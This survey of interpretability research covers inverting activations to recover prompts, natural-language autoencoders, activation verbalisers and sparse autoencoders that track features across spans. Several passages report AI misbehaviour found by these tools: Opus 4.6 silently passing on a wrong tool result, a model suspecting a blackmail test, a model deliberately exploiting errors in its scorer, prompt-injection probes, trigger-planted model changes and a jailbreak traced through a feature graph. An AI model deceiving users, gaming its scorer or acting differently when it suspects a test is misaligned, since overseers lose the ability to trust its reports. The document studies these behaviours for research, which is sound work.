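Many operations in a language model look as if they should lose information, so one might expect different prompts to end in the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this practically never happens. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-layer activation at the final position of prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. If the weights start from ordinary random values, then after any finite number $T$ of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1,

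$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

with probability one. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is injective.

The proof uses the squared distance between the final activations of two different prompts, treated as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because every operation in the model is. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. Some choice of weights always separates the prompts, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts first differ at the fifth token, for example, one attention head that copies that token to the last position is enough. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate the prompts with probability 1. This remains true after training, because a gradient-descent step can stretch or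 bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into the thin set. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

In billions of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same final activation. The theorem has exceptions, such as a model that gives two tokens identical embeddings or rounds its numbers coarsely. It also assumes exact arithmetic. The final activation of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow at most $2^{12{,}288}$ combinations. There are roughly $2^{16{,}000}$ prompts of 1,024 tokens, so some must share an activation at that precision, even if no one ever finds two that do.

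The theorem gives no practical way to find the prompt from its final activation. Trying every ten-token prompt would take about $10^{47}$ runs of GPT-2. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search by using the activations at every position of a layer. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens. Once the algorithm has the first $t-1$ tokens, it only has to find the token that reproduces the activation at position $t$.

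Suppose the vocabulary is `a`, `b` and `c`, and the hidden prompt is `a b`. SIPIT first runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that only `a` matches the activation at position 1. It then tries `a a`, `a b` and `a c`, and only `a b` matches at position 2. This takes at most six runs. With only the final activation, there would be no way to confirm the first token separately, so the search would have to cover all nine two-token prompts. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary, SIPIT needs at most about 500,000 runs, and it can use gradients to choose which tokens to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final activation alone to future work.

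Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower variant on GPT-2 small, which also needs the activation at every position. It starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's activation is close to the target. It then checks which nearby token reproduces the activation. The method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Since 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, much of the search at that setting happens in the final check. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower method took 17.8 and 30.6 seconds per token at its two settings.

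The slower method adds a clear error signal. After a wrong token, the mismatch with the target activations jumps and keeps growing, because every later activation depends on the mistake. By the end of the prompt, the total mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery, so an attacker can recognise a failure without knowing the original text. The method recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its errors involved common function words.

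### Information the model holds and information it uses

These results matter for privacy, since anyone who stores or sends a full set of activations is in effect sharing the text. They reveal much less about how a model works. The injectivity theorem also covers an untrained model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about black holes, yet its final activation still identifies a prompt about them. Recovering a word from an activation therefore can't show that the model uses the word.

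An earlier method has a stricter test for what an activation contains. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, count a piece of information as present only if changing it would move the activation noticeably. For an activation $z$, they look for the set of inputs

$$B = \{x : \min_t D(f(x)_t, z) \le \epsilon\},$$

where $f(x)_t$ is the activation at position $t$ of input $x$, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. If all the inputs in this set have John as their subject but differ in every other way, the activation encodes "the subject is John" and little else. To find such inputs, Huang and colleagues train a decoder to generate text from an activation. They then run each text through the original model and keep it if its best-matching position falls within the threshold.

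One test model counts letters. Given `vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:`, it should write 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. In one example with three occurrences of "g", the activation at the "g" after the bar closely matched activations from inputs with either three or four occurrences. After the first layer's MLP, only inputs with three occurrences still matched closely. In the next layer, the model had copied the count to the colon, and the matching inputs there had "c" or "m" after the bar as often as "g". An exact-recovery method might still find the original letter at the colon, but the model no longer represented it strongly.

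This example also shows that the threshold can miss information the model uses. The count was only weakly present before the MLP, but the MLP still used it. A small difference in an activation can matter if a later component amplifies it. Huang and colleagues therefore used activation patching to confirm the route from the letter to the colon. They also chose a threshold that gave readable concepts, so the result depends partly on what the analyst expects a concept to look like.

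InversionView also worked on larger models. Researchers had previously identified 26 attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete the sentence about Mary and John. InversionView suggested a different interpretation for only three of them.

### Writing text that matches a direction

InversionView trains its decoder to reproduce source texts and checks the matches afterwards. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, make the match itself the training goal. Their Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or MAEM, takes a direction $v$ and writes a text $x$, which receives the score

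$$s(v, x) = \max_{1 \le t \le |x|} \cos(v, h_t(x)).$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the activation at position $t$ when the original model processes the text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and first trains on pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for generating texts that score high at layer 42. The direction can be any vector, including one that doesn't come from a real prompt.

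A text's maximum cosine with the direction depends only on its best-matching token. Suppose text A has a cosine of 0.9 at one of its ten tokens and 0.1 at the rest, while text B has a cosine of 0.6 at every token. Text A has the higher maximum (0.9 against 0.6), but text B has the higher mean (0.6 against 0.18).

For a phrase such as "black hole", taking the maximum over tokens seems better than taking the mean. The model assembles the phrase at "hole", and a mean would penalise the words needed to reach that point. The maximum is less suitable for a property that the model represents throughout a passage, such as tone, because a brief spike scores as well as a steady signal. Text after the best match also doesn't affect the score, because later words can't change the activation at that position. In training, De Schamphelaere and colleagues score only the last 16 tokens, so the best match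 must come near the end.

MAEM matched target activations more closely than corpus search, the usual way to find texts that activate a direction, did with a corpus of 10 million tokens. On 400 held-out passages, the average cosine with the target activation, excluding the component that all activations share, was 0.80 for MAEM's first attempt, 0.87 for the best of 64 attempts and 0.60 for corpus search. MAEM learned only from English web text and directions from a model of English, but it also beat corpus search in 12 of 21 other languages and domains, even though the search used text from the domain being tested.

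An analyst can check each text by running it through the model and comparing the resulting activation with the target, without trusting another model's judgement. But a high cosine similarity only shows that the text is enough to produce a similar activation. At a cosine of 0.80, 36% of the target's squared length is still unmatched. The score also doesn't show which words produced the match. For example, when a prompt asked about a large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair" and which appears on a state flag, MAEM wrote a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag. The flag alone might account for much of the similarity. An analyst could measure how much "bear" contributed by replacing it with another animal and scoring the text again.

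### Describing an activation with a natural-language autoencoder

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, trains two models together. The verbaliser reads one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from.

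Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at random points and writes what a language model might be representing at each stopping point. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the guesses.
2. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor's output $\hat{h}$ is close to the real activation $h$, that is, when $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ is small. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

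The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The second stage doesn't directly reward true statements, but the descriptions can still be informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the activation at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a direction. Adding that direction at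 the line break produced a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. When they replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme didn't change.

#### One position or several

Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations.

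The researchers ran the verbaliser at the last ten positions of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. This makes sense if neighbouring activations share most of their context while the verbaliser invents different details each time. But the same verbaliser writes every description and may repeat a mistake, so repetition isn't independent confirmation.

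A rule that keeps only repeated claims would also discard anything the model represents at a single position. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive. They needed the descriptions from both the answer token and the tokens before it to reach that conclusion.

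Sampling positions can miss even information that the model writes down. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the researchers read 50 random positions from each response and looked for signs that the model suspected a test. They found these signs in fewer responses than the number in which the model openly stated its suspicion. Even positions next to the written suspicion often showed no sign of it. Reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of descriptions, which is roughly where the researchers consider the method impractical.

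#### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

An independent test on Qwen2.5-7B compared two kinds of first-stage guesses to see how much they matter. Claude wrote sensible guesses for one autoencoder and false statements loosely related to each passage for the other. After reinforcement learning, the two autoencoders explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but 7.6% of the first one's claims were true, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the first autoencoder's figure from 21%.

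Part of the reason may be that most of the reconstruction depends on the current token. Even the false guesses usually included the correct last word of the passage. A third autoencoder, which started from guesses about only the end of each passage, reached 0.67. A verbaliser can therefore get most of its reward by describing one token and its immediate surroundings, so training does little to make it describe the wider passage correctly. For a concept that spans many tokens, a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that the description is correct.

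Reinforcement learning removed text that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, it disappeared within 100 training steps. These experiments used a small model and little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 has a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, but its claims are true much more often, about 64% of the time for themes and 24% for details.

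### Comparing written examples with descriptions

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM against a natural-language autoencoder, the Jacobian lens and corpus search. The first two rows of the table cover steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to push the output towards a concept. For each vector, a judge chose among ten concepts. In the other rows, a method succeeded if the right word appeared in any of its eight texts or, for the Jacobian lens, in its top ten tokens.

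| Success rate (%) | MAEM | Autoencoder | Jacobian lens | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors for text concepts | 95.8 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 61.4 |
| Steering vectors for persona traits | 83.7 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Unstated theme of a passage | 28.4 | 48.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Unstated step in a factual question | 50.0 | 81.5 | 20.7 | 31.5 |
| Topic that the prompt tells the model to focus on or mentions | 40.5 | 38.1 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

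MAEM and the autoencoder identify steering vectors about equally well, but the autoencoder finds unstated concepts more often. Its texts are about four times as long, which gives it more chances to include the right word. When a judge decided whether the texts named the concept, and the scores were corrected for lucky matches, the gap on themes shrank to 31.4% for MAEM against 38.2% for the autoencoder and was no longer significant. The autoencoder kept a clear lead on factual questions. The comparison with the lens also depends on which layers are used, since pooling the lens's results over eight layers doubled its success rate on factual questions to 41.3%.

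MAEM was weaker on exact strings and on structure. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made small trained changes to the model so that it wrote certain words after a trigger, then gave MAEM the direction that detects the trigger. When the trigger was a topic word such as "Norway", 69% of MAEM's texts named it. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of MAEM's texts contained it, while corpus search found it 5% of the time. MAEM also failed to activate 29% of the sparse-autoencoder features that respond to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those that respond to topics. Its texts are less varied than corpus passages, and feature descriptions based on them matched 38% of the passages that activate a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on the corpus.

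In the last row of the table, MAEM named the topic in 57.1% of cases when the prompt merely mentioned it, but in only 23.8% when the prompt told the model to focus on it. MAEM may therefore have picked up a word from the prompt rather than what the model was focusing on.

### Does the text come from the activation or from the reader?

Concept Lens reads the prompt when it proposes phrases. MAEM and natural-language autoencoders receive only an activation, but they could have the same problem. An activation contains information about the prompt, so a capable verbaliser could extract the clues to a riddle and work out the answer itself. Its description would then be right even if the model under study had never inferred the answer.

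Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use "privileged" for information that an analyst can get from a model's internal state but not from its input and output. They tested two methods that answer questions about activations. Patchscopes reads one position, and LatentQA, which needs training, reads all positions in a layer. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model averaged 64% when it received the question and the original text but no activations, so a high score on these questions doesn't require privileged information.

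Li and colleagues then trained models to reconstruct the input from activations at layer 15. They measured overlap with the original using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. The reconstruction was nearly perfect when the models used activations from all positions, at 95.46, but scored only 6.47 or 13.34, depending on the reconstructing model, when they used the last position alone.

| Detail in the original text | From one activation | From all activations |
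|---|---|---|
| US release date: May 2, 2003 | September 23, 2003 | correct |
| Team's new stadium in 2005: Pizza Hut Park | Emirates Stadium, with the right year | correct |

The text recovered from one activation had the right kind of event and sentence structure, but the wrong date and stadium. This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which guarantees that different texts have different activations but not that the differences are large enough for a trained model to detect. The better of the two single-position models was also still improving when training stopped, so 13.34 isn't an upper limit. Still, a method that reads all positions has easy access to the whole text, so good answers from it are especially weak evidence of privileged information.

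A stronger test uses facts that only the model under study was trained on. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food, then used verbalisers without that training to read the attributes from its activations. The two methods tested, LatentQA and Patchscopes, both scored zero. They then reversed the roles, training only the verbaliser on the facts, so that a faithful reading of the activations should contain none of them. LatentQA still gave the attribute from the verbaliser's training in 12% to 45% of cases, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. Some of this may be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes makes many attempts per question. But the higher scores are hard to explain by guessing, and suggest that the verbaliser used the person's name to recall the attribute from its own training.

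One response is to separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train one model to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from the text's last activation, without showing the model a question. Training favours reconstructions that preserve the gist, the details, and any names and numbers. A second model then answers questions using only the reconstruction, so an analyst can inspect the reconstruction to see whether an error came from the reading or the answering.

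Zhao and colleagues' method scored up to 0.62 on questions about gist and detail using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The model that judged the answers had also supplied the training rewards, which may account for part of the gain. In a further test on summaries of patient notes, scored by a different judge, the method invented a patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for earlier methods. It gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so the improvement came from leaving names out.

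The scores measure how well a reconstruction matches the source text, but Li and colleagues ask a different question. Including "black hole" in a reconstruction of the event horizon prompt would not raise its score, even if the model had inferred that concept.

Natural-language autoencoders receive no question that could hint at an answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see as an advantage over question-answering methods. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it is hard to tell whether information in a description came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. In one audit, the method helped an automated investigator with no access to the training data discover that a model was deliberately exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. The verbaliser was a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained the same information.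 The finding was useful for the audit, but it doesn't show that the activation itself contained the explanation.

Li and colleagues suggest testing a verbaliser on inputs where its answer differs from that of the model under study. If the verbaliser switches to the studied model's answer when it receives that model's activation, the activation must have supplied something that the text alone did not.

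## Learning features and probes over spans of text

A standard sparse autoencoder reads one position at a time, so its output grows with the length of the text. If 128 features are active at each position, an analyst has 128,000 feature values to look through for a 1,000-token answer at a single layer. Many of them describe only the current word or its grammar. To tell whether the whole answer is about chemistry, or sarcastic, or wrong, the analyst has to combine these values. Several research groups have therefore changed how the autoencoder learns, so that some features describe a sentence, a turn or a whole document.

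### Why per-token training mixes topic with wording

The training loss of a standard sparse autoencoder adds up one term per position. Shuffling the activations across positions and documents would change neither the loss nor the best set of features, so nothing in training rewards a feature for staying active through a paragraph. For a chemistry text containing "acid" and "solution", an autoencoder could learn one feature for chemistry and one for each word, or it could learn "acid in a chemistry text" and "solution in a chemistry text". The sparsity penalty may even favour the second option, which needs one active feature per position instead of two.

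Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express the same point as a statistical assumption. If we read the loss as a Bayesian estimate, its sparsity penalty $\mathcal{R}$ corresponds to the prior

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda \mathcal{R}(z_t)\big),$$

which treats the feature lists at different positions as independent draws from one distribution. It also implies that the model needs about as many features at the first token of a text as at the thousandth. Real activations don't fit this picture. In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues measured, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations took up more dimensions later in a text.

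A prior only sets a default that the data can override. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that features from ordinary autoencoders persist to some extent. After a feature fires, later activations stay more aligned with its direction than usual. The effect lasts longer in real documents than in control texts that string together sentences from different documents. So the lasting information is present, but per-token training does not reward the autoencoder for collecting it in separate features.

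### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for lasting properties. Let $u_t$ be the values of these high-level features at position $t$, and let $z_t$ be the values of all features. Leaving out constant offsets, the loss is

$$\|h_t - D_u u_t\|_2^2 + \|h_t - D z_t\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}.$$

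The first term makes the high-level features reconstruct as much of the activation as they can by themselves, and the second lets the other 80% fill in the detail. The third compares $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, drawn from many texts. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level features of the later token in pair $i$ and those of the earlier token in pair $j$. The term is then

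$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\log \sum_j e^{S_{ij} - S_{ii}} + \log \sum_j e^{S_{ji} - S_{ii}}\Big].$$

The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the autoencoder could keep the loss low by giving every text the same high-level features.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2b. Probes on the new features were much better than probes on ordinary features at identifying which exam question a token came from and the subject of that question. The two kinds of probe were about equally good at identifying parts of speech. The gain on question identity follows almost directly from the loss, which rewards similar features within a text. The gain on subjects is better evidence for the method, because the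 loss pushes two texts apart even when they share a subject.

The method assumes that a lasting property shows up at neighbouring tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, object that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that the high-level and low-level features didn't differ clearly in how long they persisted. On Pythia, the high-level features changed more from token to token than the low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11, where lower means smoother). On Gemma, they changed less, as intended (0.10 against 0.15).

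### Learning how long each feature lasts

Luo and colleagues' own method doesn't decide in advance which features should last. Each feature $j$ has an ordinary sparse activation $a_{j,t}$ and a state $s_{j,t}$ that carries over from one token to the next:

$$s_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, s_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}.$$

The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from the states. Training sets a separate persistence $\lambda_j$ for each feature, up to a limit of 0.999. After a feature stops firing, its state halves every token if $\lambda_j$ is 0.5, and about every 69 tokens if $\lambda_j$ is 0.99. Training raises $\lambda_j$ when carrying the feature forward helps the decoder rebuild later activations.

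Most features were fast, and a small group were slow. On Gemma-2-2b, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as the best standard autoencoder. However, it used more features to do so, with between 400 and 500 having a non-zero state at any moment, compared with about 20 active features in the standard version. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 states per token, reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard autoencoders.

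The slowest 1% of features were harder to describe than the fast ones. On a test of how well a description predicts where a feature fires, descriptions of Gemma's slow features scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast ones. Slow features tended to fire at punctuation and conjunctions, where some models gather information about a clause or sentence. As a group, they tracked the topic well. Luo and colleagues joined exam passages on different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. A probe using the slowest features did nearly as well as one using features chosen with the help of subject labels.

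They also tried the method on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They replayed transcripts from an agent through Gemma-2-2b, trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text, and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders gave the clearest signal at the end of the text, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while slow features kept more of the signal.

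Part of that result follows from the design, because a slow state is a running average and retains an old activation whether or not the model still represents the injection. The researchers got separate evidence by intervening on Gemma's activation when they asked it whether an injection had occurred. Pushing the activation along the slow-feature direction changed Gemma's answer more than pushing it along the other directions did, so Gemma responds to that direction when it acts as a monitor. The experiment doesn't show what influenced the agent, which was a different model, Llama-3.3-70B.

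### Separating what carries over from what is new

Lubana and colleagues divide each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new at the current token. Both use the same decoder $D$, and training minimises

$$\|h_t - D(z^{\text{pred}}_t + z^{\text{new}}_t)\|_2^2 + \lambda \mathcal{R}(z^{\text{new}}_t).$$

An attention step computes the predicted part, $z^{\text{pred}}_t$, as a weighted combination of the content of earlier positions. A standard sparse encoder then encodes the remainder, which is the new information at position $t$. The sparsity penalty applies only to this remainder, so only the new information is assumed to be independent between positions.

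On web text, this method reconstructed Gemma-2-2b's activations as well as the best standard autoencoder, with a normalised error of 0.139 for both. Lubana and colleagues then had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens belonged to the same event. Standard features showed little similarity between tokens, whether or not they belonged to the same event. In the sentence "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable parts grouped the words according to the correct reading, while standard features grouped them according to the misleading one.

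The predictable part isn't sparse, so an analyst can't read it as a short list of features. By Luo and colleagues' count, the attention step also adds about a billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features, while a Persistent SAE adds one number per feature. Finally, the split doesn't follow topics. When a text turns to gardening, the topic is new at its first mention and predictable from then on, so it appears in both parts.

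### What different kinds of pooling favour

The simplest way to describe a span is to pool, which means combining the values from all its positions into one. The choice of pooling method can reverse a ranking, as it can when merging token scores into word scores. Suppose that, in a 200-token text, one feature fires at 10 on a single token and another fires at 0.5 on every token. Taking the maximum ranks the first feature higher (10 against 0.5), while taking the mean ranks the second higher (0.5 against 0.05).

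| Pooling | Fires at 10 on one token | Fires at 0.5 on every token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.5 |
| Last token | 0, unless that token is last | 0.5 |
| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Highest average over 40 neighbouring tokens | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The steady feature scores ten times higher than the brief one when activations are averaged, but the brief feature scores twenty times higher when the maximum is used. With a moving window, either can score higher, depending on the window's width. The length of the text also affects the mean. In a 2,000-token text, the brief feature's mean drops to 0.005, while its maximum stays at 10.

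### Autoencoders trained on whole turns

Der and colleagues use the mean as the training data itself. They average the activations over one turn $T$ of a conversation and train an otherwise standard autoencoder on the result:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} h_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\bar{h} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{h}))\|^2.$$

Averaging over the tokens in a turn mostly cancels details that change from token to token and keeps what stays the same. The number of active features no longer depends on the length of the turn.

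Encoding the mean activation of a span differs from averaging a per-token autoencoder's features over the span. Suppose that in a 200-token span, the encoder computes 10 for a feature at one token and −1 at each of the others, and then sets negative values to zero. The average of the encoded values is 0.05. But the average before negative values are set to zero is −0.945, so the feature is off when the encoder is applied to the mean activation. A per-token autoencoder is also not trained on mean activations.

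Der and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 32,768 features, 128 of them active on average. They also built a nested version, in which half of the features must reconstruct the turn mean by themselves while the full set reconstructs each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(h_t)) - h_t\|^2 + \alpha\, \|\mathrm{dec}_{\text{in}}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{h})_{\text{in}}) - \bar{h}\|^2,$$

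where "in" marks the inner half. A third version, called decoupled, trains one autoencoder on the turn mean and another on each token's difference from it. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation.

| Autoencoder | Error on turn means | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
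| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

On single tokens, the turn-averaged version does worse than an autoencoder that always returned zero, which would score 1. The nested version comes close to the specialist on both tasks. Another drawback of the decoupled version is that an analyst can't trace effects from one set of features to the other, because adding the same vector at every position of a turn doesn't change any token's difference from the mean.

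#### A wrong answer and a judged comparison

Der and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence answer to a puzzle, which wrongly names 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stated numerical errors. The nested features also covered the mistake, but the per-token features covered digits and arithmetic without covering the mistake.

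This feature appears to represent a property of the whole answer, but it may instead respond to the kind of puzzle. The wrong number comes at the end of the sentence, so only the last few positions can hold any information about it. A mean over the whole sentence therefore mostly reflects the kind of puzzle, and chatbots may get this kind wrong so often that the puzzle alone predicts an error. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst could change 95 to the right answer, 88, and check whether the feature turns off. Der and colleagues also chose their examples by hand to show a contrast.

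The larger comparison used 2,000 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and certainty. In one test, the judge received a list of feature descriptions and had to pick the matching text out of ten. In another, it received two lists and chose the one that covered the summary more completely.

| Features | Correct match out of ten (%) | Coverage comparisons won (%) |
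|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0 | 60.2 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6 | 31.5 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3 | 3.4 |

The two tests measure different things. The maximum picks out rare words, which are the easiest way to recognise a text, whereas the mean keeps something closer to a summary of its topic and tone.

The coverage result depends heavily on the judge. With Sonnet as the judge, the win rate for turn-averaged features was 83.1%, but it fell to 49.1%, no better than chance, when the researchers supplied the first words of Sonnet's response. With Haiku 4.5, a smaller judge, supplying the first words instead raised the win rate from 62.7% to 82.7%. Embedding similarity between the descriptions and the summary fields, which needs no judge, also favored turn-averaged features over summed per-token features, but only by 0.663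 to 0.647.

The way the descriptions were written may account for some of the difference. Claude described the turn-averaged features from whole turns and the other features from highlighted tokens, so its descriptions of the turn-averaged features would tend to read more like summaries regardless of what the features represent.

A turn mean averages over the whole turn, so it can't be computed until the model finishes generating. A Persistent SAE uses only earlier tokens, so it can run during generation.

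### Feature graphs with one node per turn

A feature graph links features in different layers to show how they affect each other and the output. In the usual version, a feature that fires at 50 positions appears as 50 nodes. With $N$ tokens, $L$ layers and $k$ active features per position, the graph starts with about $N \times L \times k$ nodes. A conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 features, gives 128,000 nodes. If each feature has one node per turn instead, there are 5,120. The number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so it falls by a factor of about 600.

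Der and colleagues give the link from feature $A$ to feature $B$ the weight

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|} \sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(d_A \cdot g_t).$$

Here $\alpha_{A,t}$ is how strongly $A$ fires at position $t$, $d_A$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $B$'s average input with respect to the activation at $t$. For turn-averaged features, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same throughout the turn.

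They applied this to a conversation of 14 turns in which a chatbot first refused a request, then complied, and finally wrote repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links, and the researchers then picked out a small part by hand. This part led from the repetition back to a feature for jailbreak prompts, which try to override a model's safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. A graph from per-token features led back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The first graph gives a more believable explanation, but it may still be wrong.

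To check the weights, Der and colleagues added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn and measured the change in the target feature. They ran 36,000 of these interventions, covering the 40 strongest links in each of 300 conversations for each of three kinds of autoencoder. The effect nearly always had the same sign as the weight. Its size also correlated with the weight, but the correlation was weaker for turn-averaged features than for per-token or nested ones, and weaker in longer conversations.

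A weight includes how strongly the source feature fired, but the vector added in the check had the same length for every feature. The correlations would therefore fall short of 1 even if the gradients were exact.

Two more results suggest that compact graphs leave more out. Der and colleagues measured how much of the computation in the graphs passes through features instead of unexplained error. Nested features scored highest, followed by per-token features and then turn-averaged features. In another test, a system prompt contained 12 paragraphs with different instructions, and each of eight questions called for one of them. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. All three kinds of features did about equally well.

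### Neural chunking

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, look for recurring patterns across many neurons instead of learning a sparse code. For small networks, they sort each neuron's values into clusters and write every activation as a string of cluster labels. They then repeatedly merge neighbouring strings that often occur together, as byte-pair encoding does with characters to build tokens. These chunks can cover several steps. In small recurrent networks trained on letter sequences such as ABCD, longer patterns in the data led to longer chunks in the activations.

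That procedure takes too much computation for a large language model. For Llama-3-8B, Wu and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of every occurrence of a word and kept the set $C$ of neurons that stayed close to their average $\bar{h}_C$. They counted the word as present whenever

$$\frac{\|h_C - \bar{h}_C\|_2^2}{d} \le \Delta,$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $\Delta$ is a threshold set on training data. A third method needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of vectors such that every activation has a close match, measured by cosine similarity.

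The averaging method detected words such as "cheese" and "cheesecake" better than single features from a sparse autoencoder. Averaging had an advantage in this comparison because it used labeled examples and many neurons at once. Setting the selected neurons to their stored averages for a word also steered the model's text towards that word.

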